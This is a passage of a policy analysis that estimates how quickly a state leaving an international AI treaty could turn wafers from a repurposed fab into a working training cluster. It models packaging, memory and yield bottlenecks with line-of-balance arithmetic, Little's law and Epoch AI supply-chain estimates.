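# From first wafers to a working AI training cluster after a state leaves an AI treaty

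## The steps between a finished wafer and a training cluster

AI companies train large models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips, or more, wired together to work on a single calculation for weeks. A chip of this kind, packaged and ready to install, is called an accelerator. Examples include Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Only a handful of firms can make the main parts of an accelerator, so several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on controlling the chips. Suppose a state leaves such an agreement and owns an advanced chip factory, or fab, that made phone processors while the state was a member. It could switch the fab to AI chips, and other governments would want to know how long it would be before those chips were training a large model.

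No state has left an AI treaty and then gone from first wafers to a working training cluster, so any estimate has to rely on similar cases. It also has to include the steps after the fab, because a fab produces wafers, and a wafer cannot train anything. Each wafer is a disc of silicon carrying dozens of AI logic dies, the individual pieces that are cut from it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, already produces wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in volume in Arizona. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, the dies still go to Taiwan for packaging.

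### What an agreement might restrict

One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications a computer performs) and, outside monitored sites, clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing rate of an Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would apply to data centers and very few hobbyists. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same two limits. It appears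 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, but the supply of chips would keep growing. A commenter on the announcement preferred a variant that would heavily restrict the supply, and guessed that it might gain 15 to 30 years.

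In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and many small sites may soon be able to train a model jointly. Rules about what the chips compute are harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify such rules today but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

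A fab that has declared itself to inspectors could meanwhile go on making processors for phones and laptops. Inspectors could easily tell these from AI chips, which carry large amounts of special memory and many units for multiplying matrices. Phone processors are poorly suited to training a large model. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The danger is that the fab could switch to making AI chips, since the machines and processes for the two products are largely the same.

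### Leaving the agreement

Withdrawal here means a state's exit from an agreement that limited its AI chips or their use. A repurposed fab is a declared factory that the state switches from making other advanced chips to making AI chips after it withdraws.

If a departing state followed MIRI's draft agreement, it would have no fab left to repurpose. It would give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or permanently disable its monitored clusters and advanced chip-making equipment while the other parties observed. The scenario therefore assumes either a weaker exit clause or a state that ignores a strong one. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are hard to build. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions. Their draft also keeps open "protective actions" against a state that has left, from sabotage to military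 strikes on AI hardware. The remaining parties can use a timetable for an undisturbed buildup to judge how long they have to choose among such steps.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that used to be far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and is starting to build a data center for them. Signatories would need to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest frontier data center took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Four months is short by past practice, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months' notice, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12. Finke would drop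 the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Finke's outsider, though, already has its chips, and the agreement limits training but not chip production. A state that must first make its accelerators faces the same construction work plus all the steps from wafer to rack. Its wait could be much longer than the four months, but shorter than the two times added together, because the work can overlap.

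A difference of a few months can matter a great deal in the only formal treatment of the question among these proposals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Installed computing power doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so after two years of pause the follower would need only 5.74 months. In this example, cooperation can no longer be sustained once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. The numbers are illustrative and concern a secret advance on existing chips. A limit on chip production would slow the growth in computing power that shortens the catch-up time, and the time a state needs to restart production would then matter more.

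### Where the clock starts

The clock starts on the day the first wafers of AI chips leave the repurposed fab. This excludes the time spent designing the chip, making the masks that carry its pattern, and adjusting the production process, as well as the roughly three months an advanced wafer spends inside the fab. A timeline that starts on the day of withdrawal has to include these steps as well.

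A state that has decided to leave can make other preparations before clock zero, such as ordering equipment, hiring staff and pouring concrete while the wafers are still in process or during its notice period. Much depends on lead time, the wait between ordering equipment or parts and receiving them. A machine with a lead time of 12 months, ordered nine months before the first wafers come out, delays work for three months after clock zero.

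### From wafer to accelerator

The wafers go first to wafer test, where a machine lowers fine needles onto each die, sends electrical signals through it and records whether it works. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and engineers use the same word for the share of finished packages that work. AI logic dies are very large, so each one is likely to have a flaw. Manufacturers still use many of the flawed dies by binning, which means sorting dies by quality and switching off the bad units in partly defective ones. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies.

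An AI logic die processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the logic die. Specialized memory fabs make HBM, and a fab built for phone processors cannot simply start making it. Two or three companies dominate the HBM market.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks (HBM) into one part by mounting them side by side on an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The most widely used process is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The substrate is a multilayer board under the interposer that brings in power and spreads the connections out to the spacing of an ordinary circuit board. An insulating material called build-up film separates its wiring layers. Phone processors use smaller packages with no HBM and usually no interposer,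 so the packaging lines that served the fab before withdrawal would mostly be of no use for accelerators.

Final test checks the finished package at working speed and temperature. Makers may add burn-in, running the chips hot and at raised voltage so that weak ones fail in the factory rather than in the cluster. Packages that pass are finished accelerators. Failures at this point are expensive because rejecting a package usually means discarding good memory and logic dies along with the faulty part.

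### From accelerator to working cluster

A server holds several accelerators on circuit boards, together with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers and distributes electricity and cooling to them. The newest racks work almost as one large computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, connects 72 accelerators, and a single rack would exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents several times over.

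A network of switches, cables and optical parts that turn electrical signals into light and back connects the racks. Training depends on it heavily because the accelerators must keep exchanging intermediate results. Running a finished model takes much less bandwidth between chips, so MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict the connections so that chips could run existing models but not train new ones. A withdrawing state would have to undo any such restriction on hardware it wanted to reuse.

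The last step is starting up the cluster. Engineers switch on the racks, load software, replace faulty chips and cables, and run increasingly large trial jobs. The cluster counts as working only when it can sustain a single large training run for weeks.

Work on the site runs in parallel with work on the chips. The building needs floors that can carry heavy racks and room for pipes and cables. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. The site also needs a grid connection or its own generators, plus transformers and switchgear to deliver power at a usable voltage. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. The two lines of work meet when the racks arrive, and start-up can't begin until both are finished.

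### Two goals

A withdrawing state might want one large cluster quickly, or as much computing power as it can accumulate. The two goals can have different bottlenecks.

The first cluster means 100,000 accelerators working together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed with eight-bit numbers, would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in under three hours, and a three-month run would use more than 700 times the limit. A B200 does 16-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as an H100, and an Ascend 910C about four-fifths as fast, so 100,000 accelerators could equal about 80,000 H100s or well over 200,000, depending on the model.

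A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs few wafers by the standards of a large fab, which finishes tens of thousands a month. A wafer has room for about sixty dies of the H100's size, so with one die per accelerator and no losses, the cluster needs fewer than 2,000 wafers. With two dies per accelerator and a yield of only 30 percent, it needs about 11,000. Once a large fab is running properly, a shortage of logic wafers is unlikely to hold back the first cluster for long, so the later steps deserve close attention.

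The sustained buildup runs for two years from clock zero. Its two measures are the number of accelerators in working clusters at month 24 and the number the state is adding each month by then. Every step has a delay, the time one unit takes to pass through it, and a flow, the number of units it can complete each month. The pace of a buildup depends on both. A stockpile of parts that the state held before withdrawal and can use at once might cover much of a first cluster, but it runs down over two years, so monthly flow matters more over that period.

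### Two starting points

How much of the chain exists at withdrawal depends on how the agreement treated AI chip production. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let production continue under monitoring. The book's online notes suggest that monitoring begin with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), logic dies and later steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly. The notes also suggest monitoring key inputs, such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Article VI of MIRI's longer text would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared cluster, and would stop production where they cannot do this.

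A state that withdraws from this arrangement keeps working production lines, trained staff and suppliers who still deliver. The lines may be small, because Article VI allows the agreement's governing council to cap yearly output of AI chips at replacement plus modest growth so that no party has the spare capacity for a rapid breakout.

A particular concern in the notes is a party that joins, builds up an AI chip supply chain and then leaves. Chips become obsolete or wear out within a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones. Under MIRI's text, sales of AI chips between parties are therefore presumed approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment are not. Equipment sales need the agreement of every council member, initially the United States and China, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

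The draft's definition of equipment for making AI chips includes tools for testing and advanced packaging. Equipment for other advanced chips could move freely among the parties. A state might then legally build up a large capacity to make phone processors while its capacity to package accelerators stayed small. The line between the two kinds of equipment would be hard to draw, since the same lithography machine can print both kinds of chip, and the draft leaves the details to an annex. Article VI also ends monitoring for a plant that has properly converted to other work, although inspectors could presumably return to one that might still produce AI chips.

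Continued production also means that the state would have monitored accelerators on its soil. If it seized them, it might have a first cluster without making any new wafers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their plan and rely on verification and the threat of enforcement to answer it. The time from wafer to cluster would then show how fast the state could add to the seized chips, or replace them if other parties had removed or disabled them.

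The other starting point is a ban on all new AI chips, which the notes discuss as a fallback in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Inspectors would still visit fabs to confirm that they had closed or made only other products. After some years, the production lines that only accelerators need would be idle, converted or gone, and the people who knew how to run them might be gone too. These lines would probably include those for HBM and advanced packaging. Ordinary servers and data centers would remain because the rest of the economy uses them.

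Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world decommissioned both its existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them. They don't break that figure down, and it assumes a more thorough dismantling than the fallback does. A state with a repurposed fab would still have its lithography machines, its process engineers and a steady output of advanced wafers, so it should need less than a decade. How much less depends mainly on how quickly it could restore the steps after the fab.

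## A model of the buildup

A packaging line that takes eight weeks to turn dies and memory into an accelerator might finish 1,000 accelerators a month or 100,000. The eight weeks are the line's delay, and the monthly output is its flow. Adding machines raises the flow but barely changes the delay. A stockpile can supply the line from the first day but changes neither figure. An estimate that gives only one figure can mislead. For example, "memory is six months away" could mean that the first stacks will arrive in six months or that enough for a whole cluster will.

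### The formula

An accelerator is complete only when all its parts are in place, so the scarcest input limits the total. For each input, take the units that were in stock or arrived early enough to get through the remaining steps, and divide by the amount that one accelerator uses up. The smallest answer is the number of finished accelerators:

**A(t) = minᵢ [ Sᵢ + Qᵢ(t − dᵢ) ] / aᵢ**

- A(t) is the number of accelerators finished by time t after clock zero.
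- i stands for each input in turn: logic dies, HBM stacks, substrates and so on.
- Sᵢ is the stock of that input at clock zero.
- dᵢ is the delay between the input's arrival and the finished accelerator.
- Qᵢ(t − dᵢ) is everything delivered between clock zero and the last moment that leaves enough time for the remaining steps.
- aᵢ is the amount of the input used up per finished accelerator, including parts lost to failures.

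Stock also has to pass through the remaining steps, so it adds nothing to the total until dᵢ has gone by.

If the state has no stock of an input and deliveries run at a constant flow fᵢ from month sᵢ onward, the time needed for N accelerators is

**Tᵢ = sᵢ + dᵢ + aᵢN / fᵢ**

The input with the largest Tᵢ determines the date. Lead times enter through sᵢ, so if packaging machines arrive six months after clock zero, no accelerator can be produced in month five, however large the flow.

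A state can't store unused machine time. A packaging line that could handle 20,000 accelerators a month, but waits three months for memory, doesn't have 60,000 packages in reserve when the memory arrives. For a step like this, the count has to start when there is something to process, or the formula gives too high a total. The same rule also works for the whole cluster if servers, switches and megawatts count as inputs and the start-up time is added at the end.

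Factory planners have used similar arithmetic since the Second World War. According to the Federal Aviation Agency's *Managing a Development Program*, a technique called line of balance began in 1941 at the tire maker Goodyear, whose workforce grew from 5,000 to 12,000 in nine months. George Fouch, who pioneered it there, then joined the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, which used the technique to break bottlenecks in aircraft supply. Planners start from a delivery schedule and work backward. If 30 aircraft are due at the end of March and the engines go in two months before delivery, the 30th engine has to be there by the end of January. The resulting chart shows which step has fallen behind, though it doesn't necessarily show why or how to fix it, as AcqNotes, a reference site on US defense procurement, points out.

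The limiting input can change during a buildup, as it did in the ordinary market for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took 98 or 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity around the end of 2024. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to about 84 percent by late 2025, while their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds to 97 percent. They used only about a tenth of the most advanced logic wafers in 2025. If a company secured one component late, its other supplies could be of little use. The research firm TrendForce, quoted in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, reports that Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging, memory and substrates early, while delays in securing key components held back rivals such as Google.

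### Little's law

A line that runs steadily has a fixed relation between its delay, its flow and the number of units inside it:

**work in progress = flow × delay**

This is Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has an average of 45,000 in process. Wafers must then spend an average of 45 days in the fab, a figure that can be calculated without tracking them individually. *Are There "Laws" of Manufacturing?* (Little, 1992) calls the law a mathematical tautology. It follows from the definitions of the averages, so it doesn't need to be tested on a factory floor. But using it to find the delay of a real packaging line still requires measuring the line's flow and its work in progress.

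Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to Nvidia's unfinished chips. A die spends one to four weeks in wafer test and cutting, then about eight more in packaging, assembly and final test. So at any moment, roughly 70 percent of the unfinished chips should have reached packaging and received their memory.

Work in progress ties up a withdrawing state's components. A line that finishes 20,000 accelerators a month with a delay of eight weeks holds about 37,000 unfinished accelerators, along with nearly 300,000 HBM stacks. If the line runs at full speed from the start, all of those components go in before the first accelerator comes out.

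During those weeks the line is still filling and not yet in steady state, so inspectors who divided its work in progress by its average output so far would overestimate the delay. Little and Graves show that Little's law is nevertheless exact over any period that begins and ends with an empty line, however uneven the flow in between. A state that packaged one cluster's worth of accelerators and then stopped would meet that condition.

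### Parts for 100,000 accelerators

Nvidia's B200 is a convenient example because Epoch AI has published estimates of its parts and yields. Each B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters and 192 gigabytes of HBM, which *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Supply Chain* lists as eight stacks of 24 gigabytes. A cluster of 100,000 B200s contains 200,000 working logic dies and 800,000 HBM stacks.

More parts have to go in than come out. Epoch AI puts the share of good dies between 40 and 70 percent, most likely 60, and the share of good packages between 65 and 95 percent. A failed package takes its dies and memory with it, so at a packaging yield of 80 percent, the middle of the range, the state has to start 125,000 packages, which use 250,000 good dies and a million HBM stacks. With about sixty dies to a wafer and 60 percent of them good, the number of logic wafers is

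**(100,000 × 2) / (60 × 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 6,900**

Interposers are also made on round wafers. Epoch AI estimates an interposer's size from the dies and memory it carries, counting each HBM stack as 11 by 11 millimeters. For a B200, the total is about 2,570 square millimeters excluding any gaps, so roughly 14 fit on a packaging wafer. Each package also sits on its own substrate, and the state can save some substrates by catching faulty packages before mounting them.

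| Input | No losses | Middle case | Best to worst yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packages started | 100,000 | 125,000 | 105,000–154,000 |
| Good logic dies | 200,000 | 250,000 | 211,000–308,000 |
| Logic wafers | 3,300 | 6,900 | 5,000–12,800 |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 842,000–1,231,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 7,100 | 8,900 | 7,500–11,000 |
| Substrates | 100,000 | 100,000–125,000 | 100,000–154,000 |

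The table leaves out spares and any accelerators that fail after final test. *NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Architecture* gives the B200's rated power as 1,000 watts, so the accelerators alone would draw 100 megawatts. At 72 to a rack, they would fill nearly 1,400 racks.

At 1,000 wafers a day, the rate in Little and Graves's example, one fab could supply the logic wafers for a cluster in a week in the middle case and in less than two weeks in the worst case. In the middle case, a month's output would be enough for more than four such clusters.

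The other parts are also a small share of world production. According to industry reports that Epoch AI relies on, TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2025, so the cluster's 8,900 would have taken about four days. Two years earlier, when TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 a month, they would have taken more than half a month. A million HBM stacks would cost about $360 million at Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, or 1 percent of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. But a withdrawing state probably couldn't use that production, and its own lines might be far smaller. A line that processes 1,000 packaging wafers a month would take about nine months to process the 8,900.

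### When delay matters and when flow does

Suppose a state has plenty of dies and memory, so only packaging can limit its accelerator production. Suppose also that turning a finished wafer into a finished accelerator takes 12 weeks, with four for wafer test and cutting and eight for the rest.

With a large packaging line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, the state makes about 112,000 accelerators a month at the middle yields. Its first 100,000 are ready about 16 weeks after clock zero, and 12 of those weeks are delay. Doubling the line's capacity would save two weeks, while cutting the delay by a quarter would save three.

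By month 24 the same state has finished about 2.4 million accelerators. Doubling the line would add another 2.4 million, while cutting the delay by a quarter would add fewer than 80,000.

With a small line, however, flow accounts for most of the wait for the first cluster. At 1,000 packaging wafers a month, the state waits 12 weeks for its first accelerator and almost nine more months for the rest of the 100,000, nearly a year in all. Delay and flow contribute equally at about 36,000 accelerators a month, or some 3,200 packaging wafers. By Little's law, a full line at that rate holds 100,000 unfinished accelerators, enough for one cluster. Delay therefore accounts for most of the wait only when a full line would hold more than that.

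Suppose the state with the large packaging line starts with a million HBM stacks but can obtain only 100,000 more each month. The stockpile covers the first cluster, which is still ready after 16 weeks. But the line needs about 1.1 million stacks a month, so by then it has used up the stockpile, and the monthly supply of stacks limits production from then on. By month 24 the state has finished about 320,000 accelerators and is adding only 10,000 a month. Keeping the line fully supplied would take roughly a seventh of the 2025 world HBM market, by value.

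### Existing models

Epoch AI's accounts run this calculation backward, from chips sold to components used. They stop at the accelerator, leaving out servers, networks, cooling and power. They describe established companies with mature suppliers, and their delays are typical industry figures. The *Methodology* places the finished logic wafer 10 weeks before the sale of the accelerator, while the *FAQ* uses 12 weeks for logic and a separate Epoch AI analysis of supply constraints uses 16. Some of the difference may come from where the count starts, since the *Methodology* counts from the wafer's completion and the 16 weeks refer more loosely to its fabrication.

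A simulation published on an online forum in July 2026 models rebuilding directly, estimating how long military strikes on AI hardware would set back the United States or China. The author starts with the effective computing power (raw operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms) needed to train a model of a given ability, then estimates each country's supply from a forecast of world computing power and data on existing clusters. China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strike. The author uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to convert growth in hardware into better algorithms. The author then removes some of the hardware, reruns the timeline and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

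Destroying 50 to 90 percent of the existing computing power makes little difference, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacking chip fabs and packaging plants can cause up to nearly ten times as much delay, but has much less effect once the country has installed most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from combining both attacks and then destroying 90 percent of the new hardware every month. Even so, no strike in the final year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The overall estimate is a setback of one to five years. A government could recover much of the lost time by giving 90 percent of the surviving hardware to its leading AI project.

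The one to five years measure the wait for a certain level of AI, not the time from wafer to cluster, and software keeps improving while the country rebuilds. In most of the scenarios the country also keeps at least a tenth of its computing power, and the author assumes it spends whatever it takes to stay on its original construction schedule. The simulation adds new hardware as a single total, without separate steps for wafer test, memory, substrates, server assembly, networks, power or start-up, so its results can't show which of these would delay a rebuilding state.

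A withdrawing state also starts with an intact logic fab, so its wait should be shorter than after an attack on the fabs. But after a long ban on AI chips, it could be as short of packaging and memory lines as a country that had lost them in a strike. If it could seize monitored accelerators, it could have a cluster sooner, as could a government that reassigns hardware that survived an attack.

One participant in an online discussion of export controls gave a shorter estimate, guessing that it takes 6 to 12 months to procure and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. The participant offered no data and was describing buyers who order finished chips from a working industry. A state with a repurposed fab doesn't have to wait in a supplier's queue, but it has to make the chips. Only the installation time applies to the treaty case, and the participant didn't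 estimate it separately.

### What the model can establish without measurements

The formula can rule out some bottlenecks even with rough inputs. Suppose only one die in ten worked, far below the range that Epoch AI considers. A fab finishing 1,000 wafers a day would still produce enough working dies for the first cluster in about six weeks. A long wait for that cluster would therefore have another cause, unless the fab had trouble making AI dies at all.

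In the formula, uncertainty about packaging capacity matters more than uncertainty about packaging yield. Going from the best yield in the table to the worst raises the number of packages needed by less than half, while capacity could range from thousands of wafers a month in one state to none in another. If a state has no packaging line, the date of its first cluster depends mainly on when new equipment arrives and starts working. An inspector trying to predict a buildup would therefore learn more from counting packaging machines and memory lines than from a better estimate of yield.

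The formula can't produce a date on its own. The Federal Aviation Agency manual warns that line of balance results depend entirely on the quality of the experience data behind them, and no one has such data for a state leaving an AI treaty. Adding detail to the model would not make up for the missing data. Little recommends a simple model before any large simulation, to find the critical factors, and another afterward, to explain the simulation's results.

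The formula also treats the inputs as independent, which probably makes it too optimistic. A state with few experienced engineers may be unable to start its memory, packaging and test lines at once. Each line might look achievable by a certain month on its own, but the state could still finish all of them late.

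## What production accounts show about advanced packaging

If a state has no packaging line, its wait for a first cluster depends mainly on what the line must do and how quickly the state could get the machines. TSMC's CoWoS process is the best evidence on both, because nearly all leading accelerators used it in the first years of the AI boom.

### How CoWoS works

Packaging begins with the interposer. In *AI Expansion*, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe how the silicon version is made. Machines etch deep, narrow holes partway through a blank silicon wafer, line them with insulation and fill them with copper. These copper columns will carry power and signals between the board below and the dies above. Other machines then add several layers of copper wiring and rows of tiny copper pillars with solder tips. An interposer has no transistors,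 so it is much simpler than a logic die, but making one resembles ordinary fab work. Packaging contractors have to get silicon interposers from a chipmaker such as Taiwan's UMC. A state that owns fabs is therefore better placed for this step than for the later ones.

A bonding machine next places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder to join them. Resin fills the gaps under the dies to protect the joints from stress, and a second bake hardens it. Machines mold more resin around the dies and polish the top flat. They then turn the wafer over and grind its back to expose the copper in the holes, leaving the interposer about 100 micrometers thick, roughly as thick as a sheet of paper. After adding solder bumps to the exposed side, they cut the wafer into separate units and solder each one to a substrate. DiskMFR's *CoWoS Packaging Technology*,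 a component vendor's guide, lists the finishing parts as a protective ring, a lid and a material that conducts heat away from the chip.

Times for the individual steps are hard to find. Epoch AI allows eight weeks, with a range of six to ten, for packaging, assembly and final test together. Interposers need not add to this, since a state can make them before any dies arrive. No single step looks as if it should take weeks. Much of the eight weeks is probably testing and waiting between machines, so a state that gave one urgent batch priority might finish it sooner.

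TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*, lists three versions of the process. CoWoS-S, in production since 2012, uses a solid silicon interposer of up to about 2,700 square millimeters. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains that much larger interposers are difficult to make because a lithography machine can print only 26 by 33 millimeters at once, so TSMC has to stitch several exposures together, and because such a thin sheet of silicon can crack. CoWoS-L, in production since 2024, allows larger packages by placing small silicon bridges inside a molded layer. CoWoS-R uses copper wiring in a polymer instead of silicon, which lowers both the cost and the density of connections.

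Nvidia's H100 uses CoWoS-S, and its Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L. A state with little packaging experience would have good reason to choose a one-die accelerator like the H100 and the older CoWoS-S process. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95 to 99 percent, while CoWoS-L started lower. TSMC's yields have since improved, and *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports CoWoS yields above 98 percent.

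### Epoch AI's accounts for 2025

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and companies report revenue by business segment, not by chip, so Epoch AI estimates both supply and use. To estimate use, it draws on financial filings, analysts' reports and inventories to work out how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced, then converts those totals into quantities of parts with the same kind of arithmetic as for the B200 cluster.

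To estimate wafer supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from wafers in the 3-to-5-nanometer classes by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result because TSMC makes only about 90 percent of the world's advanced wafers. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures. It measures HBM in dollars, using memory maker Micron's estimates of the total market. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so it runs the calculation thousands of times with different values and reports the median and a 90 percent range.

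A chip sold in January was made the previous autumn, so the supply figures have to cover an earlier period than the sales figures. Epoch AI puts logic die fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about eight weeks before. On that timing, the supply for accelerators shipped in 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers and 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers. The four designers used over 90 percent of the packaging capacity and of the HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of the logic wafers. A later revision put their shares at about 87 percent of packaging, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of logic wafers.

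Outside estimates of packaging wafer use mostly agree. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, with Epoch AI at 81,000 and JP Morgan at 96,000, though the bank's figure may include chips that Google's design partner Broadcom makes for other customers. The agreement is some evidence that the estimates are accurate, but the analysts may be relying on the same supply-chain sources.

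The 16 weeks cover wafer test, cutting, packaging, final assembly and final test, plus any waiting in between. They leave out most or all of the roughly three months a wafer spends in the fab. They also leave out the manufacture of HBM, which has to be ready before packaging starts, and everything after shipment.

With packaging starting eight weeks before shipment, another eight weeks remain between fabrication and packaging. Wafer test and cutting take only one to four of those weeks. The wafers probably spend the rest in storage or finishing fabrication. Epoch AI's 10-week figure, with a range of eight to 14, is better for estimating the time needed after a treaty exit, though a new line would probably be slower at first.

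### Converting every advanced wafer

The 2025 shares give a rough idea of how much packaging a large conversion to AI chips would need. About 12 percent of advanced wafers went into accelerators, and packaging them took about 90 percent of the available capacity. Turning all advanced wafers into similar accelerators would therefore require

**0.90 / 0.12 = 7.5**

times the packaging capacity that existed. The revised shares give 8.7. HBM supply would have to grow by a similar factor.

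The same figures imply that the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers and 540,000 packaging wafers, or roughly 1.35 packaging wafers for every logic wafer. Packaging takes more wafers because an interposer has to hold the memory as well as the logic dies. The B200 cluster described earlier needs 8,900 packaging wafers for 6,900 logic wafers, which is nearly the same ratio, although those numbers also rely on Epoch AI's estimates.

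A repurposed fab finishing 30,000 wafers a month would need around 40,000 packaging wafers a month to use all its output. TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. A fab with poor yields would need less packaging capacity, because each logic wafer would supply fewer good dies. If 30 percent of its dies worked instead of 60 percent, the requirement would fall by half. The first cluster needs far less, so a shortage on this scale would mainly hold back the sustained buildup.

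### Was packaging really the limit?

The shares don't prove that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025 while logic was plentiful. TSMC built its CoWoS lines for chips of this kind, so AI designers would be the main users whether or not capacity was scarce.

Epoch AI divides by packaging capacity rather than output, so idle lines would lower the share, and a figure near 90 percent suggests that the lines were busy. Packaging may still not have been the limit, because TSMC decides how many lines to build. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) note in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC plans CoWoS capacity around the logic wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. For HBM, Epoch AI divides by the value of the memory market, so a large share shows who bought the memory but not whether the factories had spare capacity.

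The events of 2023 are better evidence. Demand for phones and PCs was weak, and Patel and colleagues report that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its capacity for 5-nanometer-class wafers, which include those for the H100. Nvidia ordered a large number of H100 wafers early, to be held in a die bank until TSMC could package them. If wafers are in storage while customers can't get accelerators, the bottleneck must come after the logic fab. HBM was also scarce that year, but Patel and colleagues called CoWoS the real bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia also blamed packaging, not wafers.

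AnandTech's *TSMC* (2023) reported that in September 2023 TSMC expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. That was a good forecast, since the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell in the second quarter of 2025. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones, and in many of Epoch AI's simulation runs demand exceeded supply in the first quarter.

The capacity that the four designers did not use may not have been free either. According to Epoch AI, this remainder could reflect other designers' chips, idle capacity, stocks held by partners or errors in the estimate. Some capacity was also of the wrong type. Industry reports described stocks of CoWoS-S building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still in short supply because of demand for Blackwell.

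By 2026 logic wafers had become scarce as well. AI companies were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which phone makers also wanted, and in March Chiam and colleagues judged that these wafers had become the main bottleneck while CoWoS was easing. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity then rose from around 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce. But in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, 3-nanometer wafers and CoWoS were both in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

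A withdrawing state would be closer to TSMC's position in 2023, with a fab that could make more AI dies as soon as it made fewer phone processors. The state could order its fab to switch, whereas companies in the ordinary market have to outbid phone makers for those wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes outbidding them as easier than waiting for new packaging capacity.

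Chiam and colleagues estimate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI chips, it could make about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more Google TPU v7s. They add that this would also require enough memory and packaging, the two things a repurposed fab would be least likely to have.

### How fast capacity has grown

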